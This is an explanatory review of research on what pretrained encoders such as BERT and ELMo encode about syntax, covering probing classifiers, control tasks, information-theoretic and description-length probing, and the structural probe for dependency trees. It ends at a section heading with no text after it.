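# What pretrained language encoders such as BERT encoded, and whether they understood

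## Pretrained encoders and the ways of testing them

BERT is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. It is a pretrained encoder, a type of model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the whole sentence. Engineers train such a network on a large amount of unlabelled text, then use some labelled data to adapt it to a task such as answering questions or finding the names in a document. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* the best results to date on eleven such tasks. Their model scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests that researchers used to compare models, 7.7 points above the previous best.

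The scores did not show what the network had learned to reach them. In a large research programme, soon nicknamed BERTology and at its height from 2019 to 2022, researchers tried to find out what BERT and related models had learned about grammar, meaning and the world. In the same years, critics argued that a network trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all.

### From a sentence to a set of vectors

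BERT's software first cuts a sentence such as "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and pieces of words. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which of two possible input passages it belongs to. The starting vector of "store" does not depend on the neighbouring words.

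BERT adds information from the surrounding words to each word's vector through a stack of processing stages called layers, all of a design called the transformer. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every word, a head computes how much weight to give each word of the sentence and mixes information from them in those proportions, so the new vector for "was" can contain information from both "chef" and "store". The layer then combines the outputs of its heads, runs the result through another small network, and passes one new vector per word to the next layer. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its vectors are 768 numbers long. The larger has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and its vectors are 1,024 numbers long.

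Each layer produces a contextual vector for every word, which is a list of numbers assigned to that word in that particular sentence. For the eleven words about the chef, the smaller BERT computes 132 of these vectors, not counting those for a few special markers that it adds to the input. Older methods gave each word a single static vector, which was the same in every sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, showed the difference with the word "play". In GloVe, a popular set of static vectors, its nearest neighbours were words like "game", "players" and "football", and none was about the theatre. Their model, ELMo, gave "play" a different vector in each sentence. The nearest match to a baseball player's "spectacular play" was another sentence about sport, and the nearest match to a Broadway play was a sentence about actors and their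 roles.

BERT is an encoder because its attention runs in both directions. In a decoder, the design GPT models use, each word's vector can depend only on that word and the ones before it. A decoder therefore computes its vector for "chef" only from "The chef", while BERT's can also depend on "food", nine words later.

### What masked-word prediction rewards

Language models are usually trained to predict the next word, but if attention runs both ways through many layers, information about that word reaches the position where the network predicts it. Devlin and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding words for the network to predict. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They did not use the marker every time because it never appears when people later use the model. From the last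 layer's vector at each chosen position, the network computed a probability for every item in the vocabulary.

The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. If the hidden word is "chef" and the network gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if the probability is 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts all the network's weights in many small steps to lower the average penalty over 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The original BERT was also trained to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text, but later studies found that dropping this task did no harm.

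Nobody tells the network what a subject is, but learning something of the kind may help it predict hidden words. The chef sentence is adapted from the Stanford NLP Group's 2019 blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which uses a close variant to illustrate this. Suppose the sentence opens a story. The chef might then find no food and go to the next store, or stock up on ingredients and return to the restaurant. The second continuation is much likelier, since it was the chef who had run out. But the words "the store was out of food" appear side by side in the original sentence, so a network that relied on such strings would favour the first. If the word "restaurant" is hidden in the second continuation, a network that somehow registers that "was" belongs with "chef" has a better chance of filling the blank, and so receives a smaller penalty.

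This argument about incentives is fairly loose. Cases like this make up a small share of any corpus, and simpler clues may often be enough (stories about chefs mention restaurants anyway). The exercise rewards a grasp of who did what, which is a reason to look for it in the vectors but doesn't show that the vectors encode it.

### Trees and distances

To look for grammar, researchers need a description of it that they can compare with numbers. Most of the work uses the dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. In one common way of drawing the tree for the chef sentence, "was" is the root. "Chef" attaches to "was" as its subject, and "ran" attaches to "chef" because the clause about running describes the chef. "To" then attaches to "ran", and "store" to "to". On the other side of "was", the words "out", "of" and "food" form a chain.

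The path distance between two words is the number of edges on the route from one to the other through the tree. It can differ sharply from their distance in the string of words:

| Pair of words | Places apart in the sentence | Edges apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 6 | 1 |
| store, was | 1 | 4 |
| chef, store | 5 | 3 |
| was, food | 3 | 3 |

Two words are neighbours in the tree exactly when their path distance is 1, so a complete table of distances determines the whole tree except for the direction of its edges. The structural probe, a method for finding trees in the geometry of the vectors, relies on this fact. Linguists use different schemes for drawing trees, and the choice of scheme can affect what an experiment appears to find. For example, a scheme that attaches "store" directly to "ran" would bring "store" one edge closer to "was".

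### Three kinds of evidence

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook, sort the evidence about what a model has learned into behavioural, representational and mechanistic. The same division fits the older work on BERT, where the corresponding methods were tests of output, probes and interventions.

A behavioural test scores a network's output without examining its internal workings. One such test changes the chef sentence to "The chef who ran to the stores ___ out of food" and compares the probabilities that BERT gives to "was" and "were". If "was" is more probable, the plural noun right before the blank has not led the model to the wrong verb. Such tests work on any system that produces output, and people can take them too. But many internal processes can lead to the same answer. A crude rule, "match the first noun", gets this item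 right without any syntax tree, and the sentence may also have appeared in the training data. Failures are hard to interpret as well, because odd wording can cause a model, or a child, to fail an item they would otherwise get right.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some linguistic property from a network's internal vectors while the network stays frozen. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues ran seventeen kinds of probing task on BERT, ELMo and an early GPT. In one task, the probe receives the vectors of two words and must decide whether an edge of the dependency tree joins them. Half of the pairs are real, such as "chef" and its head "was", and in the other half a random word, such as "store", replaces the head. Liu and colleagues used linear probes so that a good score would mean the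 information was easy to extract. On the ten test sets where they could compare with earlier systems, the best layer of the larger BERT averaged 85.1, compared with 59.9 for the same kind of probe on static GloVe vectors.

The gap between those two numbers is more informative than the first number alone. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the static vectors already reached 90.5% on a standard news corpus, and BERT added about six points. Probes did badly on some tasks, which could mean either that the vectors lacked the information or that the probe was too simple to extract it. When Liu and colleagues added a layer to the probe for grammatical errors, its score on ELMo's vectors rose from 29.4 to 47.5, although the vectors had not changed. A high score can also mislead, because a probe with enough capacity may learn the task from its labelled examples instead of reading the answer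 off the vectors. Researchers devised controls for this, but no control on the probe can show that BERT itself uses the information the probe finds.

Interventions test whether the model uses the information in its vectors. The researcher alters the vectors partway through the computation and checks whether the output changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2020) did this with a method they called amnesic probing. They removed the information that lets a classifier tell parts of speech apart from BERT's vectors, then had the model fill in blanks again. Its predictions got worse, which suggests that BERT had relied on this information. In the chef example, one might remove whatever marks the noun as singular and see whether BERT still gives "was" a higher probability than "were".

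This is the strongest evidence of the three, and the scarcest. Collecting it requires access to the inside of the model, which has confined most such studies to small models and narrow questions. In 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still describe the mechanistic evidence about linguistic understanding as sparse. A null result can also mislead, because if the network holds the same information in two places, deleting one copy may change nothing.

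### How the programme arose

Probing is older than BERT. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, introduced diagnostic classifiers to study small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one word at a time. Their networks learned to solve spelled-out sums such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". A network reading from left to right can do this in at least two ways. It can finish the inner bracket first, so that after the word "three" the running result is 8, with the ten held in reserve. Or it can keep a running total of the whole sum, which at that point is 2. Hupkes and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these intermediate quantities from the network's internal state at each step, and found that the networks followed something close to the running total. The design was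 strong because the researchers knew in advance which numbers each hypothesis predicted. The candidate procedures for English sentences are far less clear, and most later probes tested only whether a property was present.

ELMo brought the method to contextual vectors for real text. It consisted of two recurrent networks with two layers each, one running left to right and the other right to left. When Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise parts of speech, the first layer did slightly better than the second (97.3% against 96.8%). The second layer did better at telling apart the senses of a word, scoring 69.0 against 67.4. They concluded that syntax is encoded lower in the network and meaning higher. The differences are small, and choosing each word's first listed dictionary sense scored 65.9. Still, the idea that different layers hold different kinds of linguistic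 information shaped much of the later research on BERT.

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies. It reported that probes could recover a good deal of syntax from BERT's vectors, mostly from the middle layers, along with information about entity types and who does what to whom. For some kinds of fact, BERT could fill in blanks about as well as systems that consult a database. The survey also listed many failures. BERT handled numbers poorly. In a task about which expressions refer to the same person, swapping the names changed 85% of its predictions. It could state that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of its predictions also stayed the same when experimenters shuffled the words of the sentence, which is strange if BERT relies on syntax. Rogers and colleagues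 thought it more likely that BERT did not need its syntactic information for these predictions than that the information was incomplete.

The survey concluded that the field still had "more questions than answers". Different methods could contradict one another. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, scored lower than the original with one method of extracting syntax trees and higher with another. The survey's criticism of the field's methods still holds. Most studies had tried to find what the model "knows", and far fewer had examined which of that knowledge it uses to make predictions.

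The quotation marks around "knows" are theirs, and the word covers two questions that the literature often treated as one. The first is what the vectors contain and whether the model uses it, which experiments can answer at least in part. The second is whether having such contents amounts to understanding. Even if experiments showed that the vectors encode the link between "chef" and "was", and that removing it changes the predictions, someone who holds that form alone cannot yield meaning could accept this and still deny that BERT understood that anybody had run out of food, because nothing in its training tied the word "food" to anything a person could eat.

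## What a probing classifier shows about what is encoded

Researchers who trained probes on ELMo and BERT rarely defined "encoded". In practice, they called a property encoded if a classifier could learn to predict it from the network's vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, listed how researchers had interpreted high scores in early studies. Some took them as a sign that the vectors were of good quality, others that the information in them was readable or extractable, and they often left these terms undefined. Researchers were also unclear about what low scores meant. Adi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, then added in brackets that it might just not be encoded in a useful way.

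The working definition is easy to apply but too broad. If we take it literally, even labels that an experimenter made up at random count as encoded.

### How a probing experiment runs

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a typical probing experiment on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang froze a trained ELMo model, ran it over the Penn Treebank, and extracted the vector for each word at a chosen layer. The Penn Treebank is a collection of news text in which linguists had given every word one of 45 tags. They trained a probe on 39,832 labelled sentences to predict each word's tag from its vector, and scored it on sentences it had not seen.

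The simplest probe, a linear one, computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. With 45 tags and vectors of 1,024 numbers, it has about 46,000 weights. A multilayer probe first passes the vector through a layer of intermediate units, which lets it respond to combinations of features. With 1,000 such units, it has over a million weights.

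A score of 97% means little without a baseline. One baseline is the same probe on static vectors, which Liu and colleagues used in the comparison with GloVe. Another is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained context-free word vectors but ran them through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on its output still got 96.3% of the tags right, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer. The random network's output still contains information about the input word, and most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can get most tags right.

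### Control tasks and selectivity

The main difficulty with probing is that a strong enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from vectors that preserve the identity of the words, regardless of what ELMo has learned. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn a task this way.

For the part-of-speech control, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. In "The chef ran to the store", "the" might be a verb both times, "chef" a preposition and "store" an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because it was trained before they existed. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing that word's tag. For words that weren't in its training data, the probe can only guess.

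They then defined selectivity as a difference between two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test text has 200 words, 190 of which also occur in the probes' training data. A larger probe gets 194 real tags and 188 random tags right, so its selectivity is 97 − 94 = 3 points. A smaller probe gets 192 real tags and 130 random tags right, so its selectivity is 96 − 65 = 31 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have got nearly all its answers by memorising each word's tag. The smaller one is much worse at memorising, so more of its score probably comes from how the vectors are arranged.

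On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A multilayer probe with 1,000 intermediate units predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting it down to 10 intermediate units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Dropout, the usual remedy, switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did not help.

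Even the linear probe learned most of the random part-of-speech tags that Hewitt and Liang invented, so by the working definition ELMo encodes those tags.

Hewitt and Liang considered a probe's accuracy as well as its selectivity. In a harder task, the probe had to identify each word's head in the dependency tree, while in the control it had to attach each word to itself, to the first word or to the last. The multilayer probe did slightly better on the control than on the real trees (93.0% against 92.3%). But it also beat the simpler probe on the real trees by more than three points, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about trees.

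Selectivity also complicated the comparison of ELMo's layers. Like Peters and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang found the first layer slightly ahead in accuracy, but the second was well ahead in selectivity:

| Vectors | Accuracy, linear probe | Selectivity, linear probe | Accuracy, multilayer probe | Selectivity, multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
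| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and predict its tag from that. On the second layer, the probe has to rely more on information ELMo derived from context. This seems plausible for parts of speech. They also describe the second layer as more selective for dependency edges, but with the simpler probe their selectivity figures are 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second, and the first layer is five points more accurate.

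### The argument that probing cannot find new information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the worry behind control tasks. They proposed that "how much do the vectors encode?" should mean "how much information do they carry about the property?", and that information theory already has a measure for this, called mutual information:

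I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the tag and R the vector. H(T) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, because the probe's average penalty on new words can never be lower than H(T | R). This is the same kind of penalty as in BERT's training, but measured in bits. Subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and a probe with a lower penalty gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should always choose the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that finds the structure and one that learns the task.

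An awkward result of the same definition is that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself does. BERT computes the vectors from the sentence alone, so they cannot add any information about its syntax. They also lose none if, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two different words in context, because someone could then in principle recover the whole sentence from the vectors. The assumption is reasonable because the space of possible vectors is so large.

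This argument applies equally to an untrained network, provided its vectors are also unique, so it doesn't depend on what BERT learned. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how well English sentences determine the tags of their words.

Using real, imperfect probes, Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much more information they could extract from a multilingual BERT than from static vectors in eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Static vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's vectors to 0.23, so context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT outperformed the static vectors in only five of the eleven languages. For naming the relation between a word and its head (subject, object and so on), it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

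In Turkish, BERT's vectors left more uncertainty about parts of speech than static vectors did, 0.36 bits against 0.23. In theory this can't happen, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so carry all the information a static vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. The experiment measured what a probe could learn from a few tens of thousands of Turkish words, whereas the theorem is about all the information the vectors carry.

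They also objected to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single tag, so its ideal solution is a lookup table, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Selecting probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, though memorising words is a large part of learning a language. They preferred control functions, which change the vectors but not the labels, for example by replacing each contextual vector with a static one. The practical difference may be small. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz argued, with supporting experiments, that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is randomised.

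### Ease of extraction

An encrypted message also contains all the information in the original, but encryption does not make its grammar easier to see. If training does something useful to a sentence, it puts the information into a form that is easier to use. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and urged others to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

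They named one possible existing definition, in a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues on usable information, or V-information. It starts from a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can reach when it sees the vectors, and H_V(T) the lowest it can reach without them. Then:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the theorem about BERT applies. The theorem no longer holds if V includes only linear classifiers, because a network can rearrange a sentence's information into a form that a linear classifier can use. The amount of usable information therefore depends on V, so it makes sense to call a property encoded only relative to a particular V.

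The amount of data the observer gets also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replaces the ideal observer with one that learns from a limited number of examples. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors can give this observer less information than counting how often each tag occurs. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave it more information than the other contextual models did.

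In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) included the effort of learning in the probe's score. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If the tags are easy to predict from the vectors, her message can be short.

In the version that is easier to run, the online code, Alice sends the tags in portions. She sends the first portion without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits per tag, where K is the number of possible tags. Both of them then train the same probe on that portion, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the tags. The total length is:

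L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where n₁ is the number of tags in the first portion. The sum runs over all the later tags, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the most recent probe gave to the right tag yᵢ when it saw the vector xᵢ. With four possible tags and eight words, the first two tags might cost 2 bits each. If the probe then gives the right tag a probability of 0.5 for the next two words, they cost 1 bit each, and if it reaches 0.9 for the last four, they cost about 0.15 bits each. The total is 6.6 bits, compared with 16 for sending all eight tags without a probe. A probe that reached 0.9 only after many more examples would produce a longer code, even if its final accuracy were the same.

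The other version, the variational code, has Alice send the probe's weights as well:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a distribution β. The term measures how far β is from α, so weights that don't need to be specified precisely take few bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the tags, averaged over probes drawn from β.

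Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's data with a large multilayer probe, and the two gave similar results. For the online code, they were:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
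| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. These vectors identify the word, which is enough for the control task, but they don't indicate whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The code for the random tags was still much longer, because the probe had to learn them word by word. With the variational code, the probe also needed fewer units for the real tags. The training method for this code removes units that the probe can do without. On vectors from the encoder's first layer, it cut the probe's two intermediate layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

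Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov retrained the probe from different random starting weights, accuracy was sometimes higher on ELMo's first layer and sometimes on its second, but the code was consistently shorter for the first. Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly. In a task about types of phrase, accuracy was 86.4% on ELMo's first layer and 77.6% on a randomised version, but the code for the randomised version was nearly twice as long.

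For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer scores better on code length and its second scores better on selectivity. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures treat word identity differently. If it is easy to tell from a vector which word it belongs to, the tag is easier to predict, which improves the layer's score on code length, whereas selectivity subtracts that advantage. Which measure is better depends on whether the question is how easily a later system could extract the tag or how much ELMo has abstracted away from individual words. Early probing papers seldom specified which they meant.

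### An objection to control tasks, and Belinkov's assessment

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success at them comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a decoder. Alongside ordinary probes, they tried a method with no separate classifier. They put a series of vectors in front of the sentence, trained only those vectors, and read the answer from GPT-2's prediction of the next token.

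Prompting got 94.3% of parts of speech right on the trained GPT-2. When the researchers reset GPT-2's weights at random, it got 13.1%, barely more than always guessing the most common tag. A multilayer probe scored 94.0% on the trained network and 47.9% on the random one. By this comparison, prompting learned far less by itself than the multilayer probe did. The control task led to the opposite conclusion. On the trained network, prompting got 74.5% of the random tags right, more than the multilayer probe (69.6%) or the linear one (48.8%), so it had the lowest selectivity of the three.

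Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random network. Prompting's score fell to 7.7%, the multilayer probe's to 45.7% and the linear probe's to 35.8%, so success at the control task depended on the vectors as well as the probe.

Hewitt and Liang partly acknowledged this when they explained the difference between ELMo's layers by how easily a probe could identify the words. But it undermines their claim that only the probe can learn a control task. It also means that a layer can have higher selectivity just because its vectors make words harder to identify, even if it encodes grammar no better.

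Belinkov found absolute claims about the quality of a network's vectors hard to support, but thought better controls had made relative claims possible, such as that a property is easier to extract from one network than from another. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. He advised researchers to set lower and upper bounds for a probe's score, for instance with an untrained network and a system built for the task, and to measure the probe's complexity if they care about ease of extraction. Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds requires interventions.

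### Control tasks on newer models

Researchers have kept using these controls as models changed. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) reported that their probe on RoBERTa scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control. They accepted the probe because its selectivity of 33 points was in line with earlier work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, has a section on control tasks. Description length is also still used, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers both ways of computing it.

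Controls still catch mistakes. Without one, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have reported six false positives, because a multilayer probe seemed able to read an object's colour from the internal vectors of six language models. On one Llama model, the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% of the time, but the control probe reached 88%. The control also matched or beat the real probe on the other five models. The data contained only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which answers were common.

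Other researchers have adapted the idea to different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as they work through a problem in writing. The probes predict whether a state is labelled "recovering" or "failed". If success is more common at some positions in the chain than at others, a probe could do this fairly well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks every other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

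Negative selectivity is harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity while a language model trained and found it below zero for two properties of syntax trees, the depth of a word and the length of its dependency arcs. The paper's explanation is that word identity is very easy to read from the vectors, which makes the control task easier than the real one. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the model was learning something relevant even though the control probe continued to score higher.

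*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that the controls do not always apply. It says they are meant for tasks where a probe can memorise a label for each word, and that its own linear probes are too simple to memorise much. But Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of its random tags, and a given word always has the same letter counts, so the argument depends on testing the probe with words it has not seen. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), which studies forecasting models, uses the term "selectivity" for a different measure. Its control labels have no link to word types, and it acknowledges that the measure does not capture the probe's capacity. One set of tasks gained 26.70 points of selectivity and 26.71 points of plain accuracy, so the control made almost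 no difference.

A control is also an estimate and has its own error. In the preprint *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe can tell two sets of questions apart by topic or style alone, so Braun subtracted an estimate of what surface differences contributed. Across random splits of the data, that estimate varied more than the chance results Braun was testing against. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the preprint's one nominally significant finding from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

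## Syntax trees in the geometry of word vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the positions of a sentence's word vectors mirror its syntax tree. This is stricter than testing whether a probe can tell if an edge joins two words. Such a probe treats each pair separately, so it could score perfectly without showing that BERT's vectors represent the tree as a whole.

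On this view, a set of vectors contains a tree if the distance between any two words' vectors matches the number of edges between the words in the tree, so the distances alone are enough to draw the tree. But BERT's vectors also encode each word's identity, position and meaning, which affect the distances too. Hewitt and Manning therefore used a linear map to pick out part of the space and looked for the tree only there.

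### The structural probe

The probe is a single matrix, B. To compare words i and j, it subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the result by B, and adds up the squares of the numbers that come out:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The distance hypothesis is that some B makes this squared distance equal to the path distance for every pair of words. The same B has to work for every sentence, so it can't store individual trees.

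Hewitt and Manning kept BERT frozen and trained B on the Penn Treebank, choosing the matrix that minimises

Σₛ (1 / |s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d_T(i, j) is the path distance in the correct tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. The inner sum adds the errors over all pairs of words in a sentence. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating.

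To turn its predicted distances into a tree, the probe computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can't just join all the words at distance 1, because predicted distances are rarely whole numbers. One way to find the minimum spanning tree is to start from any word and repeatedly add the unconnected word closest to any word already connected.

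Distances don't show which end of an edge is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to test the depth hypothesis, that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², equals the word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. The deeper word of any linked pair is the dependent.

### Why squared distance suits trees

In the tree for "dogs chase cats", "chase" is the root and the other two words attach to it. Suppose that B puts "chase" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). The squared distances are:

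- dogs to chase: 1² + 0² = 1
- cats to chase: 0² + 1² = 1
- dogs to cats: 1² + 1² = 2

These equal the path distances. The minimum spanning tree keeps the two links of length 1 and leaves out the link between "dogs" and "cats". The squared lengths of the three vectors are 0, 1 and 1, which equal the words' depths in the tree.

Without squaring, the distance between "dogs" and "cats" would be about 1.41, when it should be 2. Placing the two nouns on opposite sides of "chase" would fix this only if the verb had no third dependent. In "dogs often chase cats", the word "often" would have to be 1 away from "chase" and 2 away from both nouns. The only point that is 1 from "chase" and 2 from "dogs" is where "cats" already is, so no arrangement works, however many dimensions the space has. With squared distances, "often" can go in a third direction, at (0, 0, 1).

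Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distances worked better, but left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, supplied one by extending this construction to any tree. The root sits at the origin, and every other word sits one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all the directions used so far. Two words m edges apart in the tree are then separated by m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is m. In the sentence about the chef, "store" is four edges from "was", so their squared distance is 4. Coenen and colleagues called this a Pythagorean embedding. A tree of n words needs at most n − 1 dimensions. They also proved that for any power below 2, some tree has no embedding in which distances raised to that power exactly equal the tree distances. For any power above 2, every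 tree has such an embedding, but they knew of no simple way to describe it.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so taking a unit step in a random direction for each edge of the tree would give roughly the right distances, without the network having to coordinate the directions.

The theorem shows that this geometry is possible for every tree, but it doesn't show that BERT has it. When Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to the larger BERT, the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others, whereas an exact embedding would give 1 for all of them. They suggested that the differences might reflect something in BERT's syntax that the standard trees leave out. A simpler possibility is that the probe fits some relations badly.

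### Scores on the Penn Treebank

The usual measure of success is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct tree's edges that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction and type. The chef sentence has eleven words, so its tree has ten edges. If a probe links "was" to "store" instead of "chef" and gets everything else right, it scores 90%.

English words often attach to their neighbours, so a rule that ignores grammar can also do fairly well. Linking each word to the next one recovers seven of the ten edges in the chef sentence, and 48.9% of the edges in the Penn Treebank's test set. Hewitt and Manning compared the trained models with this chain and with three sets of vectors that should not contain trees:

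| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Roots identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chain of neighbours) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| ELMo with an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
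| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The distance correlation measures how well the predicted distances rank the words of a sentence by their distance from each other in the tree, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline because it has the same design as ELMo's and differs only in its weights. Training added 17 points to the UUAS. On the untrained layer, the probe mostly produced chains with small deviations, so the probe's matrix had not learned to parse on its own. Hewitt and Manning did not include an untrained BERT, which would have been a closer baseline for the lower rows of the table.

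The trees also took up little of the space. Scores did not improve when B kept more than 64 or 128 numbers per vector, out of the original 768 or 1,024. Making the map non-linear, as in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), does not seem to add much either. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024), a non-linear probe on the last layer raised the score from 66.7 to 69.7 for the smaller BERT, and from 60.1 to 60.8 for the larger.

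Larger and newer models do not necessarily score higher. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) applied the probe to five models. The smaller BERT scored highest, three points above GPT-J, a decoder with six billion weights. This is weak evidence that BERT is better at grammar, because other research has found that UUAS does not predict how well a model does on grammatical tests.

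### A parser with the same matrix

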